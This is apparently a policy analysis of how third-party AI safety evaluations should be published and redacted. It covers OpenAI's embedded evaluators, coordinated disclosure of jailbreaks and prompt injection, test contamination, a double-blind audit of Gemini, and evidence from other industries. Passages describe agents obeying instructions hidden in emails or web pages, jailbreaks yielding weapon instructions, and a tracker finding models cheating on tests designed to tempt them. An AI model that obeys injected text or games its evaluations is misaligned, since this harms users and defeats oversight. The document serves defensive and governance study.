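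The agreed scope limits what METR can examine. METR can set its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a type of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed. None of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, as thezvi points out, so even unredacted reports would leave that question unanswered.

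### The dismissed researchers

In October, while still negotiating these agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. A spokesperson told CNBC they had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to working with independent safety organisations.

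Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company can have good grounds to dismiss someone for mishandling secrets, even if the recipient was an evaluator. But according to thezvi, all three had been closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face attack. Their dismissal could make other employees more cautious, whatever the reason for it. Balesni said former colleagues were worried about the company searching their phones for messages to outsiders.

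All three criticised the November agreements, arguing that the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants and that the company was retreating from Altman's promise of employee-level access. Balesni recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI. He said he asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already made a public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

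OpenAI told NPR, in response to the wider criticism, that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Anthropic had similarly said in September that there were no standards for how embedded evaluators should report their findings. The industry has not settled on a standard, but AEF-1 already covers the conditions for independent evaluations, and Transluce will use it to describe the terms of its pilot. OpenAI could have adopted more of the existing proposals.

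### Apollo uses its right to complain

Apollo insisted on being able to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and describes OpenAI's agreement to it as an essential part of the pilot. In early December, less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering only "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that this restriction could prevent Apollo from determining whether the models might act against users.

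Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said the evaluators had access to transcripts, monitoring systems, staff and the company's largest training run so far, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence decisions while talks were still open. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, which makes it hard to judge who is right.

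Still, the public learned about the disagreement while there was time to resolve it. Under the 2025 extracts, the contract's terms were confidential, so an evaluator might have needed OpenAI's permission to make the same complaint. Researchers at Nightingale expect Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. If so, readers will be able to ask whether the evidence was ambiguous or Apollo saw too little of it.

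Using the right may hurt the evaluator. Chen's reply suggests that OpenAI would have preferred to settle the matter privately, and Apollo still depends on the company for any further access. An evaluator with less money or a weaker reputation might have kept quiet. The next agreements will offer some evidence of whether OpenAI holds the complaint against Apollo.

The terms have become more specific since 2025, but they have not improved steadily, as the monitoring pilot shows.

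| Arrangement | Who reviews the text | What the company may have removed | Whether the evaluator may disclose the removal | What the public received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract extracts, November 2025 | OpenAI, with written approval | Confidential information, including the evaluator's own work; no stated limit on reasons for refusal | Contract terms are confidential | Reports by METR, Apollo and Irregular, among others |
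| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, from October 2025 | Not specified in METR's list | Not specified in METR's list | Not specified in METR's list | Three reviews by May 2026 |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI's communications and legal teams | Conclusions about risk that depend on non-public information | METR disclosed the right and said its conclusions had not changed | An evaluation with a note on independence |
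| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | OpenAI | Parts of the report, by redaction | The investigators disclosed limits on their time, scope and access | A detailed report |
| Monitoring pilot, reported October 2026 | OpenAI | Sensitive information | No, but the evaluators disclosed this rule | A broad summary of a 61-page report |
| Apollo, November 2026 | OpenAI may request redactions | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | Yes, including the effect on its conclusions | Two reports planned |
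| Transluce, November 2026 | OpenAI sees the report in advance; Transluce has editorial control | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Yes, if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions | One report planned |
| Goodfire, November 2026 | Not specified in OpenAI's description | Not specified in OpenAI's description | Not specified in OpenAI's description | Research findings planned, mainly for OpenAI's own staff |

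## Whether publication helps attackers or spoils the tests

Evaluators dispute security less than any other reason for redaction. AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, which otherwise favours publishing everything, allows passages to be cut for security and public safety. People disagree about how much of a report is actually dangerous to publish, since a company that dislikes a finding can often think of a security reason to remove it.

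A published report can do harm in three ways. It may reveal a weakness that the company has not fixed, such as the rewording that defeats the safeguards in the invented test of 40 networks. It may teach readers a dangerous skill, such as how to grow a virus. Or it may include the test questions, so that developers train later models on them and the test stops working. The mix of these risks differs from one part of a report to another.

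| Part of the report | Reveals an unrepaired weakness | Teaches a dangerous skill | Spoils the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording that defeats a safeguard | Yes, until the repair | Indirectly, by unlocking the model's answers | Yes, if the developer blocks only that wording |
| Test questions | Rarely | Sometimes, in biology and chemistry | Yes |
| Transcripts of the model's answers | Often | Yes, if the answers are correct | Yes, because they include the questions |
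| Time, tools and number of attempts | Rarely | Rarely | No |
| Scores | Slightly, by pointing to the weakest safeguards | Slightly, if broken down by task | No |
| Conclusions and their limits | Slightly, by telling attackers that a weakness exists | Rarely | No |

### Giving a company time to repair a weakness

Computer security researchers have dealt with unfixed flaws for decades. If a researcher publishes a flaw in a web browser immediately, criminals may exploit it before the maker can respond. If she tells only the maker, it may never fix the flaw. Coordinated disclosure, also known as responsible disclosure, avoids both problems by having her tell the maker first and publish after it has had time to fix the flaw.

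*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes CERT/CC, which has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. It takes reports of flaws, works on repairs with every affected company, and publishes a notice once the repairs are out. Researchers traditionally withheld their findings from the public for a few months, but they could privately warn other affected parties in the meantime, and no company could suppress a finding indefinitely.

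CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, followed a similar sequence in 2025 with ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer and use websites on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI had early access to the product and later attacked the released version. In work that began in July, it found two new flaws that could sometimes have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. OpenAI published its account on 12 September.

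The public lost very little because of the delay. Readers still learned how serious the problem was, that CAISI's attack had worked about half the time, and how quickly OpenAI responded. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers and changed its mind only after more analysis, so an evaluator should report even an apparently harmless flaw privately before publishing it.

But the detailed account came from OpenAI, which had good reason to publicise a flaw it had fixed in a day. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* referred readers to the companies' blog posts and gave no findings of their own. Readers could not tell from these notices whether CAISI had tested the repair or found other flaws that took longer to fix. Security was a reason for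 CAISI to withhold its own account only until OpenAI had fixed the flaw.

The security firm Radware found a flaw in ChatGPT that put users' Gmail data at risk, and the public heard about it soon after the repair. OpenAI told Radware that it had fixed the flaw on 3 September 2025, and Insurance Journal published *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025) on 18 September.

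Many researchers who find a flaw have nobody to report it to. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no way to report one. Only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. Rich Barton-Cooper, a critic of the present system, told SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in October 2025 about a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

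OpenAI and Anthropic pay researchers for jailbreaks that draw out information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but require them to sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to disclose even fixed jailbreaks without the company's consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that such terms protect the companies' reputations more than they protect the public. That seems right when researchers want to disclose only that a fixed jailbreak existed, but the dangerous answers it produced should stay private. Anthropic already has more open rules for jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model that help with cyberattacks. Anyone can report one without signing an agreement, and can publish after coordinating the timing with the company.

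### When a repair takes years

Most weaknesses in AI models are harder to repair than the ones in ChatGPT Agent. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read, and the agent may follow them. OpenAI expects to be working on this problem "for years to come". Google says more broadly that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's claim because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

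If the weakness really takes years to repair, a strict deadline for publishing everything would give attackers a working method against people who cannot protect themselves. Repeatedly extending the deadline would let the company keep the problem secret for good. A better rule would apply the deadline to the warning and let the evaluator withhold the method for longer. After 60 days, for example, the evaluator would disclose that the weakness exists, how serious it is, and what customers can do about it, such as not letting the agent read their email.

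AISI has published warnings of this kind. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) described AISI's conclusion that attackers could get past the safeguards of every system it had tested, though some companies' protections were better than others'. Customers can use that conclusion, while attackers learn little from it that they wouldn't already have assumed.

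Keeping a weakness secret also protects people less as time passes, because attackers are looking for it too. If they have a 5% chance each month of discovering it on their own, the chance that they have found it is 14% after three months and 46% after a year. Customers who have heard nothing by then have had no opportunity to take precautions.

Some jailbreaks work on several companies' models. If one company fixes its model in a week and the researcher then publishes the method, its competitors' models are still exposed. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on the disclosure of security flaws, therefore treats widely effective jailbreaks as a problem of coordination between companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to notify all the affected companies and governments at once. The present agreements leave it unclear whether a researcher who reports such a jailbreak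 to one company may tell another.

The British government has not settled these questions either. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre broadly supported public programmes for reporting jailbreaks. They asked for more research on how to judge a jailbreak's severity, how to handle one that works on several models, and how open the programmes should be.

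A repair deadline is even less useful for a model whose weights anyone can download, since the developer cannot update the copies people already have. Delaying publication helps only if other defenders use the time, for example to improve the filters on services that run the model. The evaluator could give those defenders a short time to prepare, then warn the public, while keeping the most dangerous methods private indefinitely.

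### Reporting a dangerous skill without teaching it

Correct instructions for a biological weapon are just as dangerous to publish after a developer repairs a model's safeguards. Evaluators in biology and chemistry can leave out the questions and answers and instead report the type of task, the number of questions, the score and how it compares with those of experts or earlier models. Reporting standards for such tests already exist.

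OpenAI's account of AISI's work on its biological safeguards illustrates how much an evaluator can safely reveal. AISI began testing in May 2025 with unusual access, including models with some restrictions removed and the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor users. It gave OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI published the kinds of repairs it made, such as software changes and further training for its filters. It also reported AISI's view that, by the end, anyone developing a universal jailbreak would probably set off enough warnings to get banned. This tells readers how difficult an attack has become without giving them the prompts to carry one out. The account does not compare OpenAI's safeguards with those of other developers, though a general comparison would have been safe to include.

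The marking scheme for a biology test can be dangerous because it contains the correct answers. *Hashmarks* (2023) proposed a way to test models in sensitive fields without disclosing more about those answers than necessary. It uses a hash, a scrambled version of an answer that lets someone check a guess but is hard to turn back into the original. Short answers are easier to recover because an attacker can try every possibility.

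Scores can occasionally help an attacker too. If a report ranked five models by how often they refused questions about weapons, an attacker would know which one to try first. He could find this out by testing the models himself, though he might get banned. He can test a downloadable model in private, so a published score saves him time but adds little he could not discover. Everyone who has to defend against the model can also learn of the risk from the score, and these defenders far outnumber capable attackers.

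Publishing a detailed breakdown is riskier than publishing only the overall result. Suppose a model could complete four of the six stages in making a weapon. An attacker who knew which four could use the model for those and look for an expert to do the other two. The evaluator could publish the overall result and give the breakdown only to a government. It should also tell readers that it has withheld the breakdown, since "four out of six" may sound safer than it is if the other two stages are easy.

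### Questions that later models have already seen

A model trained on the test questions may score higher than its abilities warrant. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare such a model to a student who saw the exam in advance. Developers call this contamination, and it often happens by accident because they train models on huge amounts of text from the internet.

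*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study as strong evidence that test material had leaked into the training of roughly half of 31 models. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* cautions that the study's abstract does not give this fraction and refers only to "substantial instances". *Double Blind Evals* also cites a 2026 study that found contamination raises scores more in larger models.

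In a safety test, contamination makes a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model refuses 60% of 200 dangerous requests, and 50 of the requests then leak. If its successor learns to refuse all 50 but is otherwise no better, it will still refuse 60% of the other 150, which is 90. Its total will be 140 out of 200, or 70%. Attackers who use their own wording will still succeed as often as before.

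Even if the report stays private, an evaluator that tests a model through the company's ordinary online service sends the company every question in readable form. The company may promise not to keep the questions, but the evaluator has to trust that it won't keep them by mistake. Evaluators therefore need to replace questions even if they never publish any. AILuminate, a safety test from the industry group MLCommons, has 24,000 prompts written by people and more in reserve, but MLCommons (2026) still expects the test to become less useful over time. An evaluator with a reserve like this could publish the questions it is about to retire, so that readers could judge whether they were any good.

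### The double-blind audit of Gemini

In August 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, and Google announced a test that hid the questions from Google and the model's weights from AVERI. AVERI used AILuminate prompts that no model had processed, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the fastest and cheapest in its family. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own secret prompts.

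Both tests ran in a secure enclave, a computing environment whose chip encrypts everything in its memory. Before sending anything, each side could check a signed fingerprint of the software running there to confirm that it was what they had agreed on. Each side then sent its secrets encrypted, and the test could run only after both had approved the code.

The design also lets one side hide code from the other. Hidden code may use only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave, so the other side can accept it without reading it. OpenMined, a nonprofit, made the software that coordinated the test. According to its *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses. AVERI decrypted and graded the answers itself.

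*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes an earlier trial with AISI and Anthropic, intended to show how a government could test a model on secret information about biological weapons. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of public biology data. As far as its organisers know, the Gemini pilot was the first to protect both one organisation's real model and another's real test.

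Trask and colleagues acknowledge that AVERI could not verify everything. Google's engineers found it too difficult to run Gemini using only open-source components, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or confirm that the code used only approved functions. AVERI knowingly accepted this limit. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to check that it matched the published source code. Google's own services signed and verified the report on what software was running.

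These gaps matter more because Google was the cloud provider, the model's owner and part of the verification process in this pilot. An enclave is meant to protect its users unless the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer conspire against them. AVERI had much better protection than on Google's ordinary service, but it still had to trust Google to some extent. It would have needed to trust Google less with a different cloud provider and an independent verification service.

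An evaluator who cannot see the weights also needs to know that the model being tested is the one customers use. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, proposes using similar protected hardware to let users check that they are talking to a model that has passed an audit. Without such a check, a company could submit an unusually cautious version for testing.

Nobody published a safety score for Gemini. The joint technical report gives no reason. MINT Research notes that AVERI gave Google a confidential report with some small-scale numerical results. The partners may have wanted only to test the method, or they may have thought the sample was too small. If a model gave two unsafe answers to 50 prompts, its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%. AVERI could still have published a result like that with its margin of error.

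The need to keep the prompts and weights secret cannot explain why the score is missing, because a percentage would have revealed neither. The software lets the two parties choose in advance who receives the result. The obstacle to publishing a score from such a test is therefore their agreement, which they could write to give the evaluator the right to publish.

### How much a report needs to leave out

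In the invented report on 40 networks, the evaluator should remove the rewording that defeats the safeguards, the transcripts that contain it and any tasks it plans to use again. It can publish the rest, including its reasons for doubting the scores. Once the company has repaired the weakness or the deadline for a warning has passed, the evaluator can also reveal that a simple rewording defeated the safeguards. If the transcripts fill a long appendix, these cuts might remove most of the pages but keep nearly all the findings.

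A report on biological weapons would need more cuts, including its examples and perhaps its breakdown by task. A report on whether a company follows its own safety rules would usually need very few. If managers skipped a required test to meet a release date, publishing that fact would not teach anyone a dangerous skill or spoil any test questions. The security argument is therefore weakest for much of the work that embedded evaluators are best placed to do. Monitoring is an exception, because attackers could use a detailed account of its gaps, and a later model trained on the text might also learn from it. OpenAI therefore had a legitimate reason to keep some of METR and Redwood's pilot report private, but probably not almost all of its 61 pages.

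A company that asks for a security redaction should have to say which harm it would prevent and when the danger will end. The evaluator can then restore a passage about a weakness once the weakness is fixed, or a test question once it is no longer in use. The only material that needs to stay secret permanently is instructions that would remain dangerous whatever the company did.

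## Whether publicity changes what companies do

Supporters of default publication assume that companies behave better when outsiders can read about their faults. Nobody seems to have tested this on frontier developers with a proper comparison group, but researchers have tested it in other industries and on an earlier kind of AI. The better studies compare companies that faced publicity with similar ones that did not. They also measure conduct, such as how often a product fails, because a company can publish more about itself without changing anything else.

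### Naming the makers of facial-analysis software

In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. The programs came from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a brand of the Chinese company Megvii. All three were wrong far more often for women with darker skin than for men with lighter skin. The audit, called Gender Shades, named the companies, and The New York Times reported on it in February 2018.

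For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 on the same photographs. They added Amazon and Kairos to the companies tested.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap between best and worst groups, 2017 | Gap in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | about 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
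| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | about 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | about 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

The named companies, Microsoft, Face++ and IBM, improved a great deal in 15 months, mostly for women with darker skin, whom the audit had highlighted. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos, the unnamed companies used for comparison, in 2017, so Raji and Buolamwini accepted that they could draw no conclusion about how fast those two had improved. Those two companies might have improved just as quickly from a worse start, or not at all. This makes it hard to tell how much of the named companies' progress would have happened anyway, and Buolamwini was also measuring the effect of her own audit.

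The companies also had some private warning. On 19 December 2017, the auditors sent them the paper with the company names removed and told them when it would become public. By publication, IBM had results from an updated program, so it must have started work before the bad press, though it knew the press was coming. This arrangement is closer to the 12-month rule for American audit firms than to immediate publication, except that fixing the program did not stop the criticism from appearing.

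The industry had made progress on guessing a person's sex, but later evidence suggests that it had not solved the wider problem. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 facial recognition programs. When the programs checked whether two photographs showed the same person, the rate of false matches was 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the program.

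IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for women with darker skin, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its program was at least 99% confident. Publicity also pushed IBM to build a more varied collection of faces, but it used photographs from the website Flickr without the consent of the people in them.

In June 2020 IBM left the facial-recognition market, and Microsoft and Amazon said they would stop or pause sales to police. Campaigners and politicians had cited the audit in the years before, so it probably contributed to these decisions. But the announcements followed nationwide protests over racial equality, which must have affected the timing more.

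### Water reports and restaurant grades

Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to give their customers an annual report on contaminants and any standards they have broken. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, followed 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that the rule reduced total violations by 30% to 44% among the larger suppliers, which had to mail the report directly to customers. Severe health violations fell by 40% to 57%, according to the Transparency Policy Project.

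Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, extended the analysis to the whole country. They found no evidence that suppliers fixed the violations customers were most likely to notice and neglected the rest, or that suppliers responded differently to customers of different backgrounds or politics.

The Transparency Policy Project adds that a 2011 report from Congress's audit agency was less optimistic, and that the mailed reports had hardly improved in scope, quality or use. Such a large effect is surprising if people made little use of the reports. Managers may have worried about what customers could read, whether or not many did. Recorded violations can also fall because a supplier tests less carefully, so a study that relies on them needs another measure of water quality.

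In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose and that customers became more sensitive to differences in hygiene. Higher scores alone could reflect more lenient inspectors rather than cleaner kitchens. But Jin and Leslie also found that fewer people were hospitalized with foodborne illnesses, and concluded that this was not just because diners had moved to the cleaner restaurants.

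In 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues disputed the hospital result, arguing that it did not hold up with better data. This was partly because a large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the cards appeared, and illness would have fallen as the outbreak ended, with or without the cards. The evidence that the cards changed inspection scores is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reduced illness.

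Restaurants had reputations to protect before hygiene grade cards appeared in 1998. Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, found that belonging to a chain and having regular customers both encouraged good hygiene, yet the cards still produced a significant improvement. In the magazine *Choices*, they gave the example of tourist areas, where restaurants tended to be dirtier because few diners would return. A company's general concern for its reputation seems to be a poor substitute for specific information that people see before they buy.

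### A promise without outside checks

After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry created a programme called Responsible Care. Its members promised to improve their environmental and safety performance, but nobody outside the industry checked whether they did, and members that did nothing faced no penalty under the programme.

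King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the sample contained 1,500 companies and that the analysis accounted for plant size and product type. Members had improved significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole. In later work that compared members' plants with similar ones, members did no better. In several versions of that analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per unit of output rose by 7% to 9% relative to the other plants.

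The promise may not have made members worse, because companies with bad reputations had the most to gain from joining and their problems may have been harder to fix. But the result shows that the public could learn little about a company's conduct from its membership. Outsiders could discover this only because American plants had to report their toxic emissions to the government, which published the figures. A researcher repeating the study on the signatories of the White House Accord would have no such data.

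Andrew King later concluded that successful industry programmes need clear and impartial checks on compliance, as well as pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cited a government report that credited his work with Lenox for helping Responsible Care to improve. If so, publishing the failure did some good, although King is not a neutral judge of his own influence. The Accord adds the outside checks that the chemical programme originally lacked, but campaigners can't use audit reports that stay private.

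### Hospitals that avoided sick patients

Publicity can also make conduct worse. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates from heart bypass operations for individual hospitals and surgeons. Surgeons can lower their death rate by operating more skilfully or by turning away the patients most likely to die.

Suppose 90 of a surgeon's 100 patients each have a 2% chance of dying and the other ten, who are much sicker, each have a 20% chance. On average, 3.8 of the 100 will die. If the surgeon refuses the ten sickest, the expected death rate falls from 3.8% to 2%, even though the operations are no safer and ten people have lost a treatment that might have saved them. Statisticians adjust the published figures for how sick the patients were, but a surgeon usually knows things about a patient that the data leave out.

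In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2002) used national data on elderly patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme. They found that the report cards did lead doctors and hospitals to select their patients. One benefit was that more of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for difficult cases. But overall, treatment used more resources and patients did worse, particularly the sickest. They concluded that the cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

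For a short period in Pennsylvania, health care providers knew they would be graded on report cards, but patients could not see the results. *Do Health Care Report Cards Cause Providers to Select Patients and Raise Quality of Care?* (Chen and Meinecke, 2012) used that period to separate providers' behaviour from patients'. According to Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012), this study and the one by Dranove and colleagues suggest that providers select patients and improve quality only when the cards are public. This complicates both sides of the argument about AI, because keeping the results private may have protected very sick patients from rejection but also seems to have removed the pressure to improve.

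A frontier developer could select its tests as surgeons selected their patients. It might invite evaluators to examine a cautious model about to go on sale, but not a riskier one that only its staff use. It might also prefer an evaluator whose tests its models tend to pass. These choices would improve the published results without reducing the risk. Evaluators can make this harder by reporting which models and tests the company refused, as Transluce has promised to do for its requests to OpenAI.

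### How companies kept their 2023 commitments

The voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 come closest to a test of public promises in AI. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed by 2024. It turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

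The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

These figures measure public evidence of good conduct, which may differ greatly from the conduct itself. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose how scores zero, even though it may have good security reasons for not disclosing it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report anything publicly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge all this and point out that companies in effect control their own scores by deciding what to publish. The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because OpenAI might have done the same things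 without signing. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories report after six months on what they have done to meet each commitment, which would at least show what they claim to have changed.

### The rise and fall of the transparency scores

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have also measured disclosure directly through the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores each company on 100 questions about how it builds, tests and distributes its main AI model. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025.

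The rise in 2024 is good evidence that a published ranking can get companies to disclose more. That year the researchers asked companies to submit their own reports, and staff at many of them spent months discussing what to include. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies released new information on almost 17 of the 100 questions on average, and that every company that had also taken part in 2023 released something new. But some of the new information was only an explanation that the company did not use human workers to create training data, which raised its score without any change in how it built its model.

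The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. The researchers rewrote many of the questions and, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains, made several of them more demanding. They also added companies with very low scores, such as xAI and Midjourney, which got 14 each. Scores also fell at companies the researchers had assessed before, so the new companies don't explain the whole fall. Amazon lost only two points and Anthropic five, which the tougher questions could easily explain, but OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and the French company Mistral 37.

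Some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers on the index, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy its training had used and how much carbon it had emitted, but no longer did so in 2025. Of the six companies that appeared in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI were the two most transparent in the first and the two least transparent in 2025.

Wan and colleagues noticed that the five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index all ranked in the middle. They suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one. IBM, which sells mainly to other businesses, scored 95. Publishing a ranking may therefore improve the worst disclosures more than the average ones, although xAI's score suggests that the risk of ranking last does not motivate every company.

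### More documents and weaker pledges

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to grade conduct as well as disclosure. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, but a panel of seven outside experts does the grading. For the July 2026 edition, the panel assessed nine companies using published material and a survey. The six areas it graded include how much a company shares with outsiders and "existential safety", which covers the company's preparations for AI capable enough to threaten humanity.

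| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | B- | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F | D- | F | F |

All nine companies got better grades for sharing information than for existential safety. This may be partly because sharing is easier. A company can publish a document in a week but may not know how to control a model that doesn't exist yet. The grades are also the experts' opinions, and the experts can give credit only for conduct they know about.

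The gap between what companies disclose and what they do is clearest in their promises to pause. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller safety frameworks. Over the same period, all of them except xAI weakened or dropped pledges to stop development on their own if the danger became too great. Some of those four now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the voluntary system as eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

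Publicity shouldn't get full credit for the new documents, which the Future of Life Institute links to approaching legal deadlines in America and Europe. Bad grades also don't reliably lead to better ones. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and its grade dropped from D to F.

Public criticism may have led Google to publish its safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro sooner, though it might have published the report then anyway. Google made the model available in March 2025 without the usual document describing its safety tests. Journalists and researchers complained, and the company published a short version about three weeks later, followed by a fuller one. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. Google kept the model on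 the market, and there is no sign that the criticism changed how it tested the model. The letter came too late to affect the original delay, but it may have made a similar delay more embarrassing the next time.

### What the successful cases had in common

A hygiene grade, a count of violations and an error rate are easy to understand, and people can use them to compare restaurants, water suppliers or programs. Some dangers from AI can be measured in the same way. In December 2026 the company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that runs 17 safety tests on models from different developers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of the tests designed to tempt it, while xAI's Grok 4.7 did so in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Prompt injections worked on Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the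 time within 15 attempts, and on one of Nvidia's models 94.3% of the time.

A customer could use these figures, and a developer would find it hard to explain away a result 60 times worse than a competitor's. But the figures cover only certain kinds of behaviour in models already available. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers of frontier models rarely report results on the standard tests of responsible AI, and that the data needed to track progress on fairness, privacy and explainability does not exist. Findings from embedded evaluators are even harder to compare. Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are each studying a different question at OpenAI, so their reports will not show whether OpenAI is safer than Google, or even whether one of the four evaluators was tougher than another.

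A single grade for a frontier developer would be easy to read but probably misleading. Phillip Leslie, who studied the restaurant cards, doubted that grades would work as well for health insurers, because customers want different things from them. He told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that insurers might also change their behaviour to suit the grading criteria, even if those criteria were wrong. It would be safer to publish several plain measures of a developer's specific faults than one overall grade.

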